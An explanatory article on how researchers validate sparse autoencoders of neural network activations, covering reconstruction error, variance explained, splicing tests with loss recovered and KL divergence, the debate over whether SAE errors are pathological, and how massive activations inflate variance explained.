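# Reconstruction and accuracy thresholds for validating sparse autoencoders

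## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does validating one involve?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, the base model, as a short list of active components called features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs because the raw activity is nearly unreadable. An SAE only approximates this activity, so anyone who wants to interpret its features must first decide whether the approximation is good enough. Researchers commonly measure how closely the SAE reproduces the activity and how much worse the base model performs when it runs on the reproduction.

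### Activations and why researchers decompose them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. This list is called an activation, and it can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds to. Others work on the output of a single component, such as an attention layer or an MLP (the feed-forward block inside each layer). Image models also have activations. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each image patch yields 768 numbers.

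A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so reading an activation one number at a time mostly fails. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a layer with n numbers encodes far more than n concepts, each as a direction in the space. That many directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable because only a few concepts are active on any one input. If the hypothesis holds, every activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, and the task is to find that set. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that a sparse, readable decomposition would be useful even if the base model computed some things in another way.

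### Encoding, decoding and training

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂. In the standard design:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction, so x̂ is b plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. The code z has many more entries than the activation, and nearly all of them are zero on a given input. The aircraft SAE has 8,192 features for an activation of 768 numbers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

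Nobody tells the SAE what its features should mean. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the active features' strengths, weighted by λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the squared error keeps the encoder from producing sparse labels that do not preserve the activation, and that the penalty keeps it from using many small entries on every input. Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but a count has no usable gradient, so they penalise the sum of strengths instead.

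The L1 penalty makes the SAE reconstruct values as smaller than they are. Suppose an SAE has one feature, the target value is 1 and λ = 1. Perfect reconstruction (z = 1) gives a loss of 0 + 1 = 1, while z = ½ gives the minimum loss, ¼ + ½ = ¾. Training therefore pushes the SAE to reconstruct only half of the true value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this effect shrinkage.

Gao and colleagues' TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on the squared error alone, with no L1 penalty. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active features directly, rather than influencing it through λ. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this fixed count makes SAEs easier to compare across models.

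### Measures on the activation itself

The plainest measure is the reconstruction error:

MSE = average of ‖x − x̂‖² over the test activations

Its size depends on the units. Double every activation, and its reconstruction with it, and the MSE quadruples. Conventions differ as well: Gao and colleagues rescale each activation to length one before they compute the error, while *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) multiplies the error by 100 for printing. A bare MSE of 0.3 says very little without such details, and the aircraft study relies on variance explained for this reason. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, write it as:

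variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

Here μ is the mean activation. The denominator is the error of a dummy SAE that always outputs μ, so a score of 0 means the SAE is no better than the dummy and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Gao and colleagues and *ProtSAE* (2025), a paper on protein models, call normalised MSE. *Llama Scope* (2024) uses the name "explained variance" for a different formula, which divides by ‖x‖² and so compares the SAE with a dummy that always outputs zero.

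L0 measures sparsity as the average number of non-zero entries in z per input, and in a TopK SAE it equals k.

### The splicing test

None of these numbers measures how the reconstruction affects the rest of the base model. To test this, researchers splice the reconstruction into the base model, replacing the original activation as the model runs.

1. Run the base model on a test text up to the layer where the SAE belongs, and take the activation x for each token.
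2. Encode x into the sparse code z.
3. Decode z into the reconstruction x̂.
4. Substitute x̂ for x.
5. Let the remaining layers, with their weights unchanged, finish the pass and output probabilities for the next token.
6. Score those probabilities, and compare the score with that of the same model on the same text without the SAE.

The effect of the substitution depends on where it happens. If x is the whole residual stream at every token, the later layers receive only the reconstruction. If x is the output of one MLP, the residual stream around that MLP still reaches them intact, so a poor reconstruction can do less harm.

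For the score in step 6 the usual choice is cross-entropy (CE), the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Subtracting the original cross-entropy from the spliced one gives the increase that the SAE caused. Since an increase of, say, 0.09 is hard to judge on its own, many papers put it on a scale:

loss recovered = 1 − (CE spliced − CE original) / (CE zeroed − CE original)

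"Zeroed" refers to another run, in which a vector of zeros replaces the activation. An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The score therefore depends on how much damage the zeros do, which varies a lot across a network.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports results for SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For one SAE on the output of the first MLP, the cross-entropy was 3.412 with the original output, 3.501 with the SAE's reconstruction and 4.339 with the output replaced by zeros. The reconstruction raised cross-entropy by 0.089 and the zeros raised it by 0.927, so the SAE avoided about 90% of the increase caused by zeros (1 − 0.089/0.927 ≈ 0.90).

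The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative when the reconstruction does worse than replacing the activations with zeros, and above 1 when the spliced model does better than the original. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.03 on a small Llama model with 64 active features, where the spliced model had a cross-entropy 0.20 lower than the original. The method chooses which layer to splice for each token, based on how strongly each layer affects the probability of the correct next token. The paper stresses that the spliced vector depends only on the preceding text, but the choice of layer depends on the correct token, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gain. A spliced model that beats the original no longer behaves like it, so a score above 1 is no better than a perfect match if the aim is to understand the base model.

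Cross-entropy looks only at the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities:

KL = sum over possible tokens of p · log(p / q)

where p comes from the original model and q from the spliced one, and researchers average the result over tokens. Suppose the original gives "mat" 0.5, "rug" 0.4 and "sofa" 0.1, the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the text continues with "mat". The cross-entropy at this token has not moved at all. The KL divergence is about 0.42, because the model has swapped its second and third choices. The SAEBench suite of tests also turns KL into a score with the zeroed model as its baseline, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes.

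The last measure is accuracy on a task with right and wrong answers. Accuracy loss can be given in percentage points, as the original accuracy minus the spliced accuracy, or in relative terms, as that difference divided by the original accuracy. A fall from 80% to 72% is a loss of 8 points, or 10% in relative terms.

### What a good score is evidence for

Validation can support three claims, each needing different evidence. The first is that the SAE reproduces its input vector. MSE and variance explained measure this directly, but they don't measure the downstream effects of reconstruction errors, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes for variance explained. Papers do not always test further. For example, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes MSE, cross-entropy recovery and KL divergence, but reports only MSE in its main text.

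Another claim is that the base model's outputs change little when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations. The splicing test measures this property, called behavioural fidelity. Gao and colleagues want it as well as a low MSE because an SAE with some reconstruction error may be missing the features that matter most for behaviour.

Interpretability research usually needs an SAE's features to match the variables the base model represents. This is called feature recovery, and it is much harder to test because nobody has a list of the true features of a real network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) build artificial activations from known directions, train SAEs on them and measure how closely the learned directions match the known ones. Both score recovery separately from variance explained. Gao and colleagues instead guessed at features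 a good SAE should contain. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text, and for each task found the single feature that best predicted the answer. They acknowledge that this relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

Some of the difficulty is inherent. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that if two of the base model's features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. A single merged direction reconstructs the pair just as well, and it uses one active feature instead of the two that a correct description needs. Even recovering the true features would have limited use. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that SAEs disentangle what a network represents but were not designed to show what it computes with those representations.

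"Faithful" can mean either of the last two claims, so a claim that an SAE is faithful is hard to use without knowing which metric supports it. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, use "faithfulness" to mean behavioural fidelity, which they assess with loss recovered. So do Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, who state that their "predictive faithfulness" does not cover whether individual features are interpretable. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), by contrast, faithfulness depends on how well the learned directions match ones already known to be in the network, and features can be "mechanistically unfaithful" even when reconstruction error is low. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, raises a related worry about transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. A transcoder could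 match a layer's outputs through a different mechanism, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps. *DifFRACT* (2026) even applies the word to normalised MSE.

### From a measure to an acceptance criterion

Researchers can use a measure to rank two SAEs, but to decide whether either is good enough to use, they also have to choose a threshold, a test set and a level of sparsity, preferably before looking at the results.

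The test set should consist of data that was not used in training and that resembles the data on which people will use the SAE. For example, the loss-recovered test in *SAEBench* (2025) uses 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from a public web-text collection. It excludes the special tokens that mark beginnings, endings and padding, because some SAEs never trained on them. *Line of Sight* (2025) illustrates the risk of a mismatch between training and test data, using a base model that answers questions about images. The model's accuracy fell only slightly when reconstructions replaced the activations of the image tokens, but dropped to near chance when they replaced those of all tokens. According to the paper, the likely cause is that the SAEs had trained mostly on image captions with simple instructions, while the test used harder multiple-choice questions.

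The reconstruction test is trivial to pass without a limit on the number of active features. SAEBench includes as a baseline principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method that rotates the activation into new axes. PCA reconstructs perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the number of entries in the activation, so it doesn't simplify anything. The total number of features also matters. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct perfectly with k = 1 by giving every possible activation its own feature, again without finding any structure.

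The four SAEs that the CLIP study trained on the output of the first MLP show how the parts of a criterion interact.

| L0 | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.892 | 90.4% |
| 85 | 0.910 | 91.8% |
| 160 | 0.943 | 93.9% |
| 598 | 0.987 | 98.4% |

All four SAEs pass if the threshold is 90% of the loss recovered. At 95%, only the SAE with 598 active features passes, and that is a lot of features for an activation of 768 numbers. None of the four passes if the 95% threshold is combined with a limit of 100 active features.

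## Why can a small reconstruction error do large damage to the model?

Reconstruction error measures how far x̂ lies from x, but not in which direction. The model's later layers react strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others, so two SAEs with the same MSE can do very different amounts of damage when researchers splice them into the model.

### The gradient argument

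Let e = x̂ − x be the error on one token and L the model's loss (its cross-entropy). When e is small, splicing changes the loss by approximately

L(x + e) − L(x) ≈ g · e + ½ eᵀHe

The gradient g lists how fast the loss changes as each number in the activation changes, and g · e multiplies every entry of the error by its rate and adds up the products. H is the matrix of second derivatives. It supplies the curvature term, ½ eᵀHe, which corrects for the fact that the rates themselves change as the activation moves. The squared reconstruction error, by contrast, is

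‖e‖² = e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²

with the same weight on every direction.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the gradient of the loss with respect to them is (0, 3). Reconstruction errors of (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1) all have a squared error of 0.01. Ignoring curvature, the first leaves the loss unchanged, the second raises it by 0.3, and the third lowers it by 0.3.

Over a whole test set, errors with opposite signs can cancel. If (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1) are equally common, their first-order effects of 0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, and only curvature remains. With a second derivative of 20 along the second axis, curvature adds ½ × 20 × 0.01 = 0.1 to each, so the changes become 0.4 and −0.2 and average 0.1. The first-order effects of random noise cancel in this way. Those of an SAE's errors may not, because the errors tend to be similar on similar inputs and can line up with the gradient.

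KL divergence has no first-order term. It is zero when x̂ = x and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is zero and the curvature term comes first:

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

The matrix F measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a change in each direction, called the curvature in that direction. An error of length ε along one direction produces a KL divergence of ½ε² times the curvature in that direction. For noise of the same length spread evenly over all directions, the average KL is ½ε² times the average curvature. An error along a sensitive direction may therefore produce many times more KL than evenly spread noise of the same length.

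These formulas hold only for small errors, and real networks can depart from them abruptly. *Activation plateaus* (2025) describes a common pattern in which later layers change very little for most of the way as an activation moves gradually from one input towards another, then change a great deal over a short stretch. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations towards random directions in GPT2-small, an OpenAI language model, and the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. A slope measured at x cannot predict such a jump. An error that is harmless on the plateau may become harmful if it grows slightly longer in the same direction.

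### SAE errors against random errors

An increase in loss alone does not show whether an SAE's errors point in unusually harmful directions. In the LessWrong post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) added a control. For each token, Gurnee measured the distance between x and the SAE's reconstruction x̂, then replaced x with a random point at the same distance from x. The random point and x̂ have the same reconstruction error, so any difference in the model's outputs must come from the direction of the error.

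The experiment used GPT2-small, 2 million tokens of text, and SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the model's residual stream. These SAEs have 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. At every layer, the SAE reconstructions did more damage than the random points, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times higher and a loss increase 2 to 4 times higher. For SAEs on attention outputs, which leave the rest of the residual stream intact, the ratio of the reconstructions' KL divergence to that of the random points was only 0.9 to 1.7.

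The SAE's high average KL divergence did not come from a few disastrous tokens, because the whole distribution of KL values had shifted. Nor can it be explained by errors compounding across the text alone, although SAE errors on neighbouring tokens are related and random ones are not. When Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, the SAE's KL divergence at that token was still more than twice that of the random control.

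Shrinkage, which makes reconstructions too short, seems to explain little of the damage. When Gurnee kept the original direction and changed only the length to match the reconstruction, the KL divergence was almost zero. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) similarly found that changes of direction in Pythia language models increased the loss by up to 42.9 times more than changes of length. Changes of length did more harm to subject–verb agreement, though, so an error that hardly affects average loss can still matter for a particular task. The results also differed in other architectures.

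Gurnee did not claim to know the cause, and the post and its replies contain several competing explanations:

- **Random noise may be the wrong control.** Gurnee imagined a model with 1,000-number activations that uses only 500 of the dimensions. Half of the random error, measured by squared length, would fall where the model ignores it. Under the quadratic formula above, that alone would halve the KL divergence, without any fault in the SAE.
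- **The SAE may leave out whole features.** A missing feature changes the activation along a direction that later layers read, whereas random noise mostly falls elsewhere. Gurnee thought something like this was probably happening, and pointed to features that are active all the time. Representing a token's position in GPT2-small takes about 20 active features, and the L1 penalty discourages an SAE from spending that many.
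- **The SAE may have the right directions with the wrong strengths.** One commenter saw the result as tentative evidence *for* SAEs. If later layers read a set of feature directions and filter out small values as interference, a random error barely touches any one direction and disappears in the filter. An error concentrated on a few features gets through. Gurnee replied that SAE errors should then always be far worse than random ones. In a test against 500 random vectors per token, many reconstructions were about as harmful as the average random vector and many others were much worse.
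- **Shrinkage may be uneven.** Restoring the length of the whole vector cannot correct an SAE that shrinks some features more than others.

Another commenter tried a similar comparison, matching the angle rather than the distance, and got the opposite result at the attention output of GPT2-small's first layer, where random perturbations produced a very large KL divergence. Layers differ in how robust they are to noise, so the ratio depends on the location as well as on the SAE.

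### A fairer control

Later work mostly supported the complaint about the control. Isotropic noise spreads evenly over all directions, while real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Heimersheim and Mendel instead drew random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and found the model much more sensitive to perturbations towards these than to isotropic noise.

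Their perturbations were also flawed, because moving from x towards another point y means adding a multiple of y − x, which partly deletes x, and deleting x is harmful whatever y is. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by perturbing along the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or random ones with a realistic covariance. This difference does not involve x, and if activations are sums of feature directions, it is also a sum of feature directions.

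Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment with both kinds of control. Isotropic noise did much less damage than the SAE reconstructions, as Gurnee had found, but the gap mostly closed with the realistic controls. At layer 6, the SAE reconstructions and the realistic random perturbations produced nearly the same KL divergence, while results at other layers varied considerably. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that the errors no longer look pathological, but they don't explain the differences between layers. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report with Mendel, expressing less confidence in its results on sensitive directions.

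Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved an activation towards either a second real activation or the SAE's reconstruction of that second activation. The model's response was almost identical in both cases, apart from a small systematic shift with the reconstruction, which they attribute to some loss of information.

SAE errors in GPT2-small are probably about as harmful as other errors with the shape of real activations, but MSE is still an unreliable measure of damage. A researcher might add isotropic noise to the residual stream, find the largest amount the model tolerates, and set that as the maximum MSE for an SAE. On Gurnee's figures, an SAE that just meets this limit would cause 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence the researcher meant to allow.

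### Sensitivity along feature directions

If a model filters out interference, as the commenter suggested, it should react more to a push along a single true feature than to an equally long push along a mixture of features. Researchers have since tested whether models react more strongly to SAE features in this way, which bears on how much harm an SAE does by getting one feature wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are more sensitive to SAE feature directions than to other directions. Lee and Heimersheim found that SAE feature directions in GPT2-small always had more effect than isotropic ones, but compared with realistic perturbations, the result depended on the type of SAE and its L0. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) reports preliminary experiments on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B that compare SAE features with contrastive directions. Each contrastive direction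 is the difference between the average activations of two matched sets of prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin. The models responded to much smaller perturbations along contrastive directions than along SAE features. In most cases, SAE features behaved like random directions, which were differences between real activations. The post presents this as evidence against SAEs finding the features that the model computes with.

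*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* is somewhat more favourable to SAEs. It pushes an activation along one direction, then another, then mixtures of the two, and records the size of push needed for a clear response in a late layer, summarising the results with an exponent p. When p = 2, the response follows a quadratic form like the curvature term above, and a mixture works as well as either pure direction, once each direction is scaled by its own sensitivity. When p is above 2, mixtures work less well. In Gemma 2-9B, the average p was 2.42 for contrastive directions, 2.28 for the SAE features that were most active in a text sample, and 2.03 for random directions.

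The two posts are consistent because the exponent does not measure how sensitive each direction is on its own. An SAE feature can need as large a push as a random direction and still have a slight advantage over mixtures. For p = 2.28, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) ≈ 1.04 times as large as a pure push to get the same response. This difference is far too small to explain a gap of 2.2 to 4.5 times, so the shape of the control noise looks like the more important factor in Gurnee's result.

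### Predictable and unpredictable error

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) splits an SAE's error into two parts. It fits a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation. The part the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. An SAE that consistently missed a few fixed directions would have a large linear error, because a linear map can recover those directions from the activation.

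In tests on published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage could not account for this, because it would make the predicted error lie along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was around 0.5.

To find out which part of the error does the damage, Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2-9B with an SAE's reconstruction at layer 20 and added back either the linear or the nonlinear part. Adding back either part lowered the cross-entropy roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would predict. This is the most favourable result for MSE in this literature, because the size of an error at this layer was a fair guide to its average effect. It is compatible with the gradient argument, since both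 parts are spread over many directions and neither seems to be concentrated in especially sensitive ones.

Training a wider SAE may not be enough to meet a threshold. At the middle layers of the Gemma models, with L0 held fixed, the linear error shrank as the SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. If that trend continues, and damage stays proportional to the size of the error, widening the SAE will reduce the damage only to a certain level, and going lower will take a higher L0 or a different method. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best code cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

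The makeup of the nonlinear error is unclear. Engels and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left more variance unexplained (59%, against 54% for the linear part), and its features were less interpretable. The researchers infer that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger SAE might still learn.

### Training on the outputs instead

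If MSE weights directions wrongly, an obvious remedy is to train the SAE on the model's outputs. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this by replacing the squared error with the KL divergence between the original and spliced models:

loss = KL(spliced outputs, original outputs) + λ‖z‖₁

The base model's weights stay frozen. Training now penalises an error only if it changes the model's outputs, so the SAE can use its limited number of active features for directions that affect those outputs and leave large but harmless errors uncorrected. Training also no longer rewards the SAE for representing high-variance directions that don't affect the outputs, though these count heavily in both MSE and variance explained.

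On GPT2-small, for a given L0, end-to-end SAEs increased the loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary "local" SAEs did. These are some of Braun and colleagues' results at layer 6:

| Training method | L0 | Features in use | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Local | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
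| End-to-end + downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An end-to-end SAE with 27.5 active features matched a local one with 69.4, but it took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

However, the outputs do not determine the activation. In the two-number example, if the outputs never depend on the first number, an end-to-end SAE can replace it with any value without changing them. Later layers can also turn quite different activations into the same prediction, so the SAE may learn vectors that produce the right output through computations the base model does not use. Braun and colleagues give the example of a feature that exploits a later-layer transformation that the original network does not use, or uses for another purpose.

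Their measurements suggest that this happens. The end-to-end SAEs reconstructed the activations of every later layer much worse than local SAEs with a similar loss. Retraining the end-to-end SAEs with a different random seed also produced quite different features, while local SAEs learned similar features each time. Several sets of features can evidently produce nearly the same outputs, so a low KL divergence is no reason to prefer any one of them.

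The "downstream" variant in the table adds a penalty on the squared error at all later layers, to keep the spliced model's activations there close to the original model's. It kept most of the gain, with later-layer errors close to those of local SAEs and features that were consistent across seeds.

Lee and Heimersheim extended each SAE's error vector to various lengths and measured the KL divergence. For local SAEs, the curve roughly followed the realistic control. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, in a layer where two activations are on average about 82 apart. End-to-end errors are long, but training has made them point in directions that change the model's output little up to a certain length. Lee and Heimersheim had also expected end-to-end features to influence the outputs more than local ones, but they found the reverse at an L0 of about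 30. They warn that equal L0 may not be a fair basis for comparison.

A little output-based training gives most of the benefit. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on MSE as usual, then switched to a mixture of KL and MSE for the last 25 million tokens, a small fraction of a normal run. This closed 20 to 50% of the cross-entropy gap between the original and spliced models. Including MSE in the mixture keeps the SAE's reconstructions close to the original activations. Other repairs, such as small linear corrections after the SAE, achieved part of the same gain but added little when combined with this method, so Karvonen suspects that they all fix the same easily corrected error.

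Lower loss did not reliably bring better features. On SAEBench, the fine-tuned ReLU SAEs got better at isolating known concepts in single features, but worse at a test that deletes features to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier. Braun and colleagues had anticipated the objection that a measure loses its value once it becomes a training target, and replied that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance. That is a good reason to train on KL but a weaker reason to accept an SAE on KL alone, since an SAE trained to match outputs can pass an output test even when the activations it produces in the model's later layers are far from the originals.

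*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen et al., 2025) proposes a repair that further complicates the splicing test. The method keeps the SAE fixed and fine-tunes the base model around it with a small set of extra weights. The loss falls because the model has learned to work with the SAE's errors, so validating the SAE as a description of the original model requires running the splicing test without those weights.

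## How can variance explained look nearly perfect when much is missing?

Variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. If a few directions hold most of that variance, an SAE can score close to 1 by reproducing those directions well, even if it reconstructs all the others badly. This problem is in addition to the one raised by the gradient argument, which concerns how strongly the model's outputs react to each direction.

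### A two-coordinate example

Suppose an activation has two unrelated coordinates, both with mean zero. The first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. An SAE reproduces the first coordinate exactly and always outputs 0 for the second. Its average squared error is 1 and the total variance is 101, so

variance explained = 1 − 1/101 ≈ 99.0%

Suppose a later layer sorts inputs into two equally common classes by the sign of the second coordinate. After splicing, that coordinate is always 0, so the layer's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

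The FVU of the whole activation is the average of its coordinates' FVUs, weighted by each coordinate's share of the variance. Here that gives (100/101) × 0 + (1/101) × 1 ≈ 0.01. The weights depend on a coordinate's scale, not on how useful it is. If the base model stored the same second coordinate at ten times the size, its variance would be 100, and the same SAE would explain only 50% of the variance.

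### Massive activations and the dominance factor

Many language models have activations as lopsided as this. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of the vector at a small number of tokens. These tokens are often also attention sinks, which attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports an entry of 17,536 at the first token in a baseline Pythia-410M model. According to Sun and colleagues, massive activations make these tokens' vectors nearly constant across layers, so they act more like extra parameters of the model than a record of the text.

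Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out the consequences for FVU. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on the middle layers of ten language models and used PCA to find the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. Its share of the total variance is w₁. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 the content variance. Since PC1 is at right angles to everything else, the squared errors add up, and the FVU splits into two parts:

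FVU total = w₁ · FVU PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU content

The SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, and errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Without that term, the formula becomes

FVU content ≈ FVU total × 1/(1 − w₁)

Delisle and Tan call 1/(1 − w₁) the dominance factor. It matched the measured ratio to within 0.2%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 99.888%, so the factor is about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance in that model but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained.

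These are the results for six of the models, with the increase in cross-entropy after splicing:

| Model | w₁ | Variance explained | Content variance unexplained | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
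| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Gemma-2-9B has the lowest variance explained of the six but also the smallest increase in cross-entropy. Pythia-70M has the least content missing but the second-largest increase. Because models differ in how sensitive they are, neither variance explained nor the amount of missing content can replace splicing or rank SAEs across models.

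A dummy SAE that outputs only the mean and PC1 explains exactly a fraction w₁ of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it would pass a 99% threshold while reconstructing none of the content. It would fail that threshold in GPT-2, but an SAE that barely passed there could still be missing about 32% of the content variance (0.01 × 31.7).

PC1 is still necessary to the model. When Delisle and Tan fixed Qwen's PC1 coordinate at its mean, the cross-entropy rose from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same to random directions changed almost nothing. But PC1 contains little information about the text. On four text-classification tasks, simple classifiers averaged 86.2% accuracy with Qwen's full activations, 86.3% without PC1 and 38.7% with PC1 alone. An SAE therefore has to reconstruct PC1 accurately, but doing so is only weak evidence that it reconstructs the rest of the activation well.

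### How SAEs reconstruct PC1

A dominant direction also affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked each SAE's features by how much the cross-entropy rose when they set a feature to zero, then checked whether the top 50 recurred in SAEs trained from other random seeds. They counted a feature as recurring if the other SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The top features recurred less often than features chosen at random. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match on average, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

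A TopK SAE can build a single direction in many ways. To output a vector of length 100 along PC1, it can use one feature that points along PC1, with a strength of 100. It can also use two features at 60° to PC1, on opposite sides, each with a strength of 100. Each contributes 50 along PC1, and their sideways parts, +86.6 and −86.6, cancel. Both solutions have zero error and fit easily within 64 active features. The sideways direction is arbitrary, so it can differ between training runs.

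Deleting one feature in the pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which creates an error of length 100. The deleted feature then looks crucial, although most of the damage may come from a vector that was never in the activation. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the top features, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this still produced 88 to 100% of the damage.

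An L1 penalty favours the single feature, because its strength is 100 and the pair's strengths add up to 200. Adding such a penalty to the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average L0 (64.00 to 63.47) and the unexplained content variance (13.94% to 13.87%) barely changed, so a criterion based on reconstruction and sparsity could not have distinguished these SAEs.

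Part of the instability depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's strength with other positive values it takes, rather than with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred without any repair, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. The problem is also confined to the top of the ranking. Features partly aligned with PC1 make up about 1% of those in use, and only about half of all features recur whether or not PC1 is handled separately.

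### Bypassing PC1

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to take PC1 away from the SAE altogether:

1. Estimate the mean and PC1 from the training activations.
2. Subtract the mean and the PC1 part from each activation.
3. Train the SAE on what is left.
4. Add the mean and the original PC1 part back to the SAE's output before splicing.

In the models whose most important features had been unusually unstable, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, excluding the features partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking worked about as well and required no retraining.

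The bypass also improved the reconstruction, though the gain was large only in Qwen-2.5-7B. In that model, unexplained content variance fell by 33.9%, and the increase in cross-entropy shrank by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other models, unexplained content variance fell by 0.8 to 4.9%, and the increase in cross-entropy shrank by 0.6 to 10.6%. The bypass probably helps because a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features on PC1 at massive-activation tokens. The bypass carries one extra number per token, the PC1 coordinate, but most of the improvement remained when Delisle and Tan cut the number of active features to 63 to compensate.

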